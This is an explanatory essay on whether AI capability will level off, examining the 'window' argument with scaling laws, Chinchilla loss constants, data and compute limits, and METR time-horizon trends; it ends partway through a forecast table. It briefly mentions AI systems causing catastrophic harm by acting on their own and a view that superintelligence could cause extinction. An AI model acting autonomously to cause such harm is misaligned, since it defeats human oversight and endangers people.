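# Whether AI capability will level off, and whether it could settle at a "just right" level

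## What the plateau claim says and what the "just right" argument adds

A capability plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a level at which the abilities of the best AI systems stop rising, or rise too slowly to matter. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can answer questions, write computer code and carry out fairly long tasks by themselves. Developers have improved them for years by adding computing power ("compute") and data and by finding better algorithms. People have long disagreed about whether that improvement will run out, and people on each side use "plateau" to mean different things.

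The "just right" argument, or window argument, adds that AI will level off above the useful level and below the dangerous level. The useful level is the capability needed to deliver most of the benefits that people hope for from advanced AI, such as a great deal of help with medicine, science and ordinary work. The dangerous level is the capability at which AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act on their own.

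### Three things called a plateau

In its simplest form, the plateau claim is that capability stops rising however much compute, data or research effort developers add. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* comes close to this, describing an apparent recognition in the industry during 2024 that larger training runs had "hit a wall" and that more data and computing time brought diminishing returns. A wall is a much stronger claim than diminishing returns, which means only that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue only for diminishing returns. In their model, the gain from extra compute shrinks so far that a company scaling up exponentially faster than its rivals eventually keeps little advantage over them. Research effort may also bring diminishing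 returns. Researchers can find each idea only once, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, and they have already used some of the easy ones, such as deleting duplicated text from training data.

"Plateau" can also mean that capability stops rising over time, whatever happens to the inputs. Two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that it "seemed to be just fine" and no more. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling) to the length of task that AI systems can complete. Growth on the fitted curve is fastest on 6 June 2025, so the paper concludes that a plateau soon is plausible but not certain. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), however,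 capability has risen past every predicted plateau so far, though one could still come.

A different possibility is that capability keeps rising but stops bringing much further benefit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes this using the economic concept of marginal returns. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. More intelligence might likewise achieve little where something else is in short supply.

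These meanings involve two kinds of return. Returns to building are how much capability developers gain from more compute, data or research. Returns to using are how much more anyone achieves in the world when capability rises. Amodei expects the two to diverge. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that AI "will continue to get smarter quickly", while other factors come to limit its effect. A commenter there objects that nobody can be confident that a much smarter system would fail to get around those factors. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and look to the outside world for the limits.

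Diminishing returns to building also don't determine what happens over time, because developers keep increasing their inputs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If each further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute, capability still rises one step a year. If a shortage of money or electricity ended the tenfold growth, capability would rise more slowly, even though it responded to compute just as before.

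AI use can also keep growing after capability stops improving. Genewein and colleagues suppose that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best system never improved again, the world could still run vastly more copies of it. This is a problem for the window argument, since harm may depend on how many systems are running, and how cheaply, as well as on how able each one is.

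### Slowing down without stopping

Two formulas show why diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. Let x be the amount of input, and let capability be log₁₀ x in one case and 1 − 1/x in the other.

| Input x | log x | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.99999 |

The curves log x and 1 − 1/x both rise more and more slowly as the input x grows. One more unit of input at x = 10 adds about 0.041 to log x and 0.009 to 1 − 1/x. At x = 1,000, it adds about 0.0004 and 0.000001. But log x passes any height h once x exceeds 10 to the power h, while 1 − 1/x never reaches 1.

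The difference between the two curves can be smaller in practice than in mathematics. Reaching a height of 20 on the logarithmic curve takes an input of 10 to the power 20, so if nobody can supply that, capability stalls below 20 even though the formula has no ceiling. A ceiling, meanwhile, may offer no protection. If the dangerous level is 0.95 on the bounded curve, an input of 20 is enough to reach it. Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which responds to the stock reply that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, but argues that this doesn't show the curve will flatten before any particular level, and he puts the burden of argument on whoever claims that it will.

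In economists' usual models of research, as with the logarithm, diminishing returns alone can never halt growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes this to their use of a power law for diminishing returns. He regards the lack of a ceiling as a by-product of this simple formula, and says that more flexible equations easily produce ceilings. So the absence of a plateau in the usual models is weak evidence that none will come.

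The shape of a progress curve can also depend on the measure chosen. If a system fails on average once in x tasks, its reliability, the share of tasks it gets right, is 1 − 1/x. Reliability cannot exceed 100%, but x, the average number of tasks per failure, has no maximum. Going from one failure in 1,000 tasks to one in 100,000 makes failures a hundred times rarer but raises reliability only from 99.9% to 99.999%. Ord draws this contrast between reliability and the mean time between failures, and finds a similar one in chess. Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players, are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. Chess programs' Elo ratings have therefore risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

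Some published arguments for a plateau run into this difficulty. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The curve flattens towards about 95%, and at the high end a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) uses the older MMLU test, on which the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The rise in spending is evidence about cost, but the shrinking gains are much weaker evidence about capability. No system can score above 100% on either test, so gains in points have to shrink near the top even if the systems are improving as fast as ever.

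### Capability as a profile

All of this treats capability as a single quantity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they criticise what they call the linear model, in which AI moves up one scale from "narrow" systems that do a few tasks, through artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about human level, to superintelligence that exceeds people at practically everything.

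They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can be good with some and hopeless with others. To measure intelligence with a single number, someone would have to list the types of task, decide how much each counts, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another with different but about equally defensible weights would give a very different number. They call intelligence "massively multidimensional" and say AI is likely to be "strange", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with odd mistakes even where it excels. We therefore can't infer that a machine has broad ability from a high IQ test score, or rule it out because of a silly error.

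Genewein and colleagues do use a single scale, the Legg–Hutter score, at least as a theoretical reference point. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. They accept that actual systems may have jagged abilities on any concrete set of tasks. The score is precisely defined, but it only partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because someone who wants to know whether a system can design a drug or a weapon has no particular reason to weight tasks by their simplicity.

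If capability is a profile, different parts of it can level off at different times. Ord observes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which a program checks the system's answers and rewards the correct ones. Performance may plateau where no such check exists. A system could then keep improving at mathematics and programming while its judgement on open-ended questions stayed the same. In an essay that Asia Times republished in 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines AI surpassing Terence Tao at mathematics but never getting much better than thoughtful people at deciding where to have lunch.

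If capability is not a single scale, the window argument's two thresholds, "useful" and "dangerous", refer to combinations of abilities. Running a laboratory may take many abilities, whereas one outstanding strength, such as finding security holes in software, might be enough for serious harm. *There is no IQ for AI* describes a political drawback of the single scale, which is that it encourages people to expect a natural point at which everyone will agree that AI has gone too far, and to put off action until then.

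### The window argument as six premises

The window argument has no standard version. The one here combines claims that different people make separately, and several of those people would reject the conclusion.

1. **Capability levels off.** The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence has an optimal bound, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* finds a plateau soon plausible.
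2. **It levels off above the useful level.** Smith comes nearest to this, since he thinks AI could raise productivity greatly without ever being far smarter than people.
3. **It levels off below the dangerous level.** Narayanan and Kapoor supply part of a case by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interest, but they do not hold premise 1.
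4. **The useful level lies below the dangerous level.** *Bounded AI might be viable* assumes something like this in proposing a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities.
5. **All this holds for every ability that matters, and for all deployed systems together.** None of these writers defends it, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account makes it hard to defend.
6. **The plateau lasts.** Chollet's bound would last if it exists, while *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* expects language models to level off and very dangerous AI to arrive eventually all the same.

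Premises 2 and 3 imply premise 4, because a plateau can lie above the useful level and below the dangerous one only if the useful level is lower. Anyone who rejects premise 4 can therefore reject the window argument without examining data on AI progress. Amodei gives a reason to reject it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The AI that raises civilizational concerns for him is the same "powerful AI" whose benefits he had described earlier, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. But the benefits he had in mind were very large, and a reader content with smaller ones could set the useful level lower and keep the premise.

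Critics of premise 1 often argue only against a plateau near human level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, says in *The Problem* that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work as a collective, because more compute gives digital systems advantages such as faster processing, larger working memory and exact copying of everything a system has learned. They still expect limits somewhere, whether from diminishing returns or from hard limits on effective compute, and stress that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

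How long a plateau lasts depends on its cause, and Ord lists several possibilities. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would face events it could not predict, and the resources of one solar system are finite. At a much lower level of capability, silicon chips or neural networks may reach their limits, training data may lack the information that a skill requires, or the first self-improving systems may stall. The limits of perfect reasoning would be permanent, but a limit of neural networks lasts only until somebody finds a better method, and a shortage of data only until somebody collects more.

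Among forecasts, *A Medium Scenario* (2025) resembles the window argument in that it sketches a future where AI has large effects but falls short of superintelligence. However, it covers only the next few years and was written partly to identify threats to prepare for, so it does not claim that AI would stay at that level or that the level is safe.

### Limits that people choose

A natural plateau is different from a limit that people impose. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agreement under which an agency would set legally binding limits on computation in the signatory countries. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve, because a fixed limit would permit ever more capable systems. *Bounded AI might be viable* also relies on a deliberate choice by developers, who would keep each system inside the zone, strong in some abilities and weak in others. Neither proposal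 needs premise 1. Both matter most if capability would otherwise keep rising, and both depend on people complying, which a natural plateau would not.

One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, the Capability Caution Principle, states that without consensus "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) takes this to mean that it is safer to assume no upper limits until there is concrete evidence of them. This goes further than the principle's wording, which, read literally, also warns against confidently assuming that no limit exists. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn interviewed, defended planning for maximally capable AI by comparing it to cryptography, where the default is to prepare for the worst case. If the assumption proved wrong, he said,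 "we will still be in great shape". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues similarly that an institution that prepares for further progress and meets a plateau "has lost nothing".

This reasoning leaves out the money and attention that preparation takes. Dan Weld, another of Conn's interviewees, feared that worry about superhuman AI would distract from nearer problems such as job loss. But the principle is still relevant to the window argument, which assumes that an upper limit exists and that it falls between two levels nobody has yet measured.

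## How capability grows with compute and data

Much of the evidence about an upper limit to AI capability comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They describe how well a language model predicts text, given its size and the amount of text it learned from.

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage, called pretraining, can run over trillions of tokens.

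The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers average it over a long text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the making of a scaling law into four stages. Researchers choose a range of model sizes and amounts of data, train a model at each, measure the losses, and fit a curve to them. They can then extend the curve to models that would be too expensive to train as an experiment. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind produced the best-known law in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

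L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a, b and E are fitted constants. The term A/N^a is the loss that remains because the model is too small to capture every regularity in the text. The term B/D^b is the loss that remains because the model was trained on a limited amount of text. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks towards zero as N and D grow, leaving only E, the irreducible loss.

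Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model ten times as large with ten times as much data needs a hundred times the compute. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A 2020 scaling law had favoured much larger models and less text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the proportions had the same benefit as a 1.75- to 4-fold increase in compute, with the larger gain for larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and some developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run.

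### A hundredfold increase in compute

Hoffmann's team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). The constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, A/N^a is 0.085 and B/D^b is 0.142, so the reducible loss is 0.227. Adding E gives a total loss of 1.921. With ten times the parameters and tokens, the two terms fall to 0.039 and 0.074, and the reducible loss falls to 0.113, about half of Chinchilla's.

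In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found a mistake in these constants. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table shows the example worked out with both sets of constants.

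| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, 2022 | Total loss, 2022 | Reducible loss, 2024 | Total loss, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.227 | 1.921 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.113 | 1.806 | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.056 | 1.750 | 0.030 | 1.848 |

Both versions show diminishing returns. On the 2022 constants, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.115 and the next by only 0.057. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b) when developers split compute optimally between model size and data. That exponent is about −0.155 with the 2022 constants, so halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute, compared with about 49 times with the re-estimated constants. According to Genewein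 and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that pace, halving the reducible loss takes around three years without better algorithms.

The two versions differ much more on the floor, E. The re-estimate raised it by 0.124, which is more than the gain from the first hundredfold increase in compute.

### What the irreducible loss limits

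E stands for uncertainty in the text itself. A reader who doesn't know the family can't be sure what follows "My sister's name is", and neither can a larger model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses a model's loss exactly as the loss of a perfect predictor with the same context plus a term for how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. More parameters and more data reduce that term but don't change the perfect predictor's loss.

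So E limits how well any system can predict a certain kind of text from a certain context, but not what the system can do. A perfect predictor of mathematics papers would have to know which steps could validly follow at each point in a proof, which is a great deal of mathematics. Its loss would still be above zero because mathematicians can word the same step in many ways. Choices of wording probably account for much of the loss in ordinary text and have little to do with ability. E also sets no limit on training methods that reward correct answers, since these do not aim to predict text.

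E also has no single value for language in general. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimates floors from how prediction improves as a model sees more of the preceding text. For the same model, OLMo, the floor is 0.69 bits per character on wiki text and 1.20 on poetry. Across four models on one collection of web text, it ranges from 0.71 to 0.84. The estimate also depends on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor for programming code, while an alternative called Farseer gives one near zero. The paper defends the lower figure by arguing that any sufficiently long passage occurs only once in a finite collection, so the text before a token fully determines it. That is true of a fixed collection, but it doesn't make new text predictable.

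Some recent models may already be close to the lowest loss they can reach. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for its test conditions, and the best model it reports, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, only about 7% of that model's loss is reducible. Further pretraining could still make models much more capable. On the 2022 constants, only 12% of Chinchilla's loss was reducible, and later models became far more capable even though they had only that 12% left to reduce. The extrapolated floor is also uncertain enough that the paper repeats its calculations with 0.638 as the floor.

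### From loss to ability

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant, while a single digit may decide whether a calculation is right. The effect is larger on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time.

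Performance on individual tasks also does not reliably improve as pretraining loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on programming code.

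Other studies find more regular patterns. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of different sizes trained on a limited dataset that was expanded in different ways. Their average accuracy on five language tests falls on a single curve when plotted against loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this literature and reports that loss corresponds to capability across changes of scale and architecture if the pretraining data stay the same.

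These results can be reconciled. Averaging over several tests smooths out the odd behaviour of each. On harder tests, such as mathematics problems, where small models do no better than chance, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer. This prediction can improve long before the model gets anything right. Lourie and colleagues look at tasks one at a time, and they allow that better techniques may eventually make the irregular tasks predictable. For now, the loss is a fairly good guide to general ability but not to when a particular ability will appear. The window argument requires forecasts of particular abilities, because the dangerous level may depend on one or two of them.

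### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

In the loss formula, loss does not fall with the logarithm of compute. If it did, both hundredfold steps in the table would reduce loss by the same amount, and loss would eventually drop below zero. The common claim that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute and data, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, must therefore concern some other measure of capability.

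Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a measure from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They used no information about compute to build the scale, yet capability on it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

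Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data to estimate how quickly capability rises with compute. On average, a model's capability score rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39. Going from GPT-4's score of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 without better algorithms would take about 500 times as much compute. Estimates based on the individual families range from 190 to 6,300 times.

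The logarithmic claim holds up fairly well on this scale, but that result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Ho's team also compared its capability scores with time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. The score is roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fitted time horizon is exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score. Combined with the average slope, this implies that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 to the capability score and makes the tasks about four times as long.

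Returns diminish on either measure, since doubling compute lengthens the tasks by only about half. But equal steps on one scale correspond to equal multiples on the other, and the data don't show which scale rises in step with benefit or harm. The combination is also rough, because the slopes come from three families of four models each, and Ho's team calls its interpretation in terms of time horizons "fairly speculative".

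When model size and training data grow in equal proportion, the number of training tokens rises only as the square root of compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore requires about 3.2 times as much text, and text may be the input that runs out soonest.

### When human text runs out

If the amount of data stops growing, B/D^b stops shrinking. With the 2022 constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a reducible loss of 0.142, compared with Chinchilla's 0.227. A shortage of text therefore puts a floor on loss that is higher than E.

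In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. They projected that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on extra text. The scaling law gives a roughly similar date. Under it, training text should double each year if compute grows fourfold, so a developer who started from Chinchilla's training set in 2022 would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030.

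By then, pretraining would have achieved most of the reduction in loss that the formula allows. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is the right amount for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute to train. Its reducible loss would be 0.045, a fifth of Chinchilla's, and without more text even an infinitely large model could remove only another 0.014. These figures are only rough, because they extend the curve far beyond the models used to fit it. Repeating text helps for a while, but each further pass improves the model less.

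Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by training systems on data the systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. They also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Developers have turned to several new inputs, each with diminishing returns.

Synthetic data is text that AI systems produce for training. A model can rewrite a scarce document in different styles, or turn a textbook chapter into worked exercises, so that the next model is trained on the same material in more forms. Rewriting cannot add facts that neither the document nor the model contained. New information has to come from another source, such as a calculation, an experiment or a person who checks the result. Unchecked mistakes also pass into the next model. Synthetic data is therefore cheapest and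 most useful where answers are easy to verify, and becomes more expensive as developers move to subjects where verification requires research.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts each problem many times, and the training algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This requires problems and a way to check the answers, but no human-written solutions. It works best when the model succeeds some of the time. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all receive the same reward, and the algorithm can't tell which steps to make more likely. At a success rate of 50%, the result of each attempt carries one bit of information. At one success in a thousand, it carries about 0.011 bits on average, and the model needs an average of a thousand attempts to succeed once. Long tasks make this worse, because a model may run for hours before it gets a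 single pass or fail.

Developers can also use more compute when the system answers a question. The system can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and choose among them. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. Ten attempts then have a 40% chance of including at least one success, and a hundred have a 99.4% chance. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, from 5 percentage points for the first to 0.4 for the fiftieth. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer, which again favours mathematics and programming.

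This extra computation has contributed a good deal to recent progress. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the benchmark results of many models with the cost of running them. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores rose about half as fast once the paper held the cost of running the test constant. Rising cost explained much less of the progress on a mathematics test and a programming test. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may be the reason, because it can improve a model without directly making its answers more expensive.

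Developers can use compute to generate training data that partly replaces human text. They can let a system reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce those answers more directly. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this is already happening. However, each new correct answer takes more compute to find as the remaining problems get harder.

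### Money, chips and electricity

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three rates. Each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third. The product is 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold.

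Growth in spending is the easiest of these to imagine stopping. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, a company that spends $10 billion this year would spend nearly $1 trillion five years from now. Few investors would pay that unless earlier models had earned enough to justify it. How far spending can grow therefore depends partly on how useful AI becomes, and a disappointing model could end the growth sooner.

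Electricity raises a similar problem. If the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, while chips do 50% more computation per unit of energy each year, the power needed would grow about 2.7-fold a year, or 135-fold in five years. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build. A shortage of any of them would probably slow growth well before stopping it.

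Capability could keep rising after that point. If spending levelled off but hardware and algorithms kept improving at their current rates, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale of Ho and colleagues, progress would continue at about 60% of its former speed. If hardware also stopped improving, algorithms alone would sustain about 45%. These percentages are probably too high, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and their work could slow if compute stopped growing. The pace also depends on how much of that research AI systems can take over. A plateau lasting many years would therefore require a shortage of money or power at the same time as a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

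### Better algorithms and the price of a fixed capability

The rate at which algorithms improve is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. When they instead track the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Much of the spread comes from the slope relating capability to compute. If more compute raises capability only a little, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. The shallow slope of the Llama 3.1 family, for example, gives an estimate of twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust that figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

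Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running models, as opposed to training them, about threefold a year. They considered only models that anyone may download and run, because competition keeps profit margins on those low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

The total price of a fixed capability has fallen faster. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on the science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value, and about half as fast across all models. It fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

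It is less clear whether the price of a fixed capability has kept falling since then. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. From April 2025 its combined index rises by 0.31 a year, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. All twelve of the study's intervals include zero. Its token counts come only from July and August 2026, and 66% of its observations apply those counts to earlier months. The study concludes that its data cannot distinguish a rise from a fall, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier decline.

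Gundlach's team found two trends that matter for the window argument. Costs at the frontier are rising, as we would expect from diminishing returns, and could eventually make a further step unaffordable. But the price of a fixed capability is falling, so high cost offers only temporary protection.

### Looking for a ceiling in the curve

Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as showing fast improvement followed by an eventual plateau. The loss curve has to flatten because loss cannot fall below E, just as test scores have to flatten near 100%. A plateau in either measure therefore doesn't show that the underlying ability has levelled off.

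It is hard to tell even where the loss curve flattens. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs with the standard method. They then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. For a given target loss, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute required by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another.

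Part of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, by between 2% and 180% in the four sets. A better search does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the smallest possible, but whose estimates of the compute needed differed 74.6-fold. Over the range of the experiments, a curve with a high floor and a steep approach to it can look almost the same as one with a low floor and a gentle approach. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 14 is about two years of growth and a factor of 146 is about three and a half.

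Over the range researchers have tested, loss has fallen by roughly the predicted amount each time developers multiplied compute and data in proportion. These gains require exponential growth in compute and data, so they could end if that growth stops. But the loss curve shows no level at which ability stops rising, and it doesn't show which levels of ability are useful or dangerous.

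## Whether the record over time shows levelling off

The early part of a sigmoid is so close to an exponential that a record of exponential growth can't rule out a ceiling. On the logistic curve, the best-known sigmoid, the relative growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the current level, K is the ceiling and k is the rate at the very bottom of the curve. The relative growth rate has therefore fallen by only 1% when the level reaches 1% of the ceiling. It has fallen by 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and by half at the midpoint, which is also the inflection point, where the curve is steepest.

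To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster has to measure how much growth has slowed. If it has slowed by a fraction s, the ceiling is A/s. When s is small, a slight error in measuring it changes the estimate a lot. The table shows the estimates when the measured slowdown is five percentage points too high or too low.

| Actual slowdown | Actual ceiling | Estimate if 5 points too high | Estimate if 5 points too low |
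|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100A | 17A | no ceiling |
| 10% | 10A | 6.7A | 20A |
| 25% | 4A | 3.3A | 5A |
| 50% | 2A | 1.8A | 2.2A |

In the first row, an error in one direction puts the estimated ceiling at a sixth of its true height, and the opposite error makes growth appear to speed up. The estimate becomes good only around the midpoint, when one doubling remains.

### METR's time horizons

Most of the dispute about levelling off concerns data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates a system's time horizon. METR has 228 software tasks, each scored by a program. Software engineers make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without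 a valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. AI systems attempt each task several times. METR then fits a curve on which a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%, which for GPT-4 is 4 minutes.

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) still showed a doubling time of seven months over the whole period. But *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

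These growth rates are too uncertain to rule out a nearby ceiling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a recent doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range from 3.7 to 5.1, so the growth rate could be about 16% higher or lower. Even if a forecaster knew the original growth rate exactly, a 16% slowdown could go unnoticed. On a logistic curve, a slowdown of that size puts the ceiling at about six times the current level. At one doubling every 4.3 months, a sixfold rise takes eleven months.

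The same analysis fitted four kinds of trend to METR's data up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model. All four matched the existing data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI systems would complete tasks of a given length with a 50% success rate.

| Trend | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
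| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating (S-shaped) | almost never | almost never |

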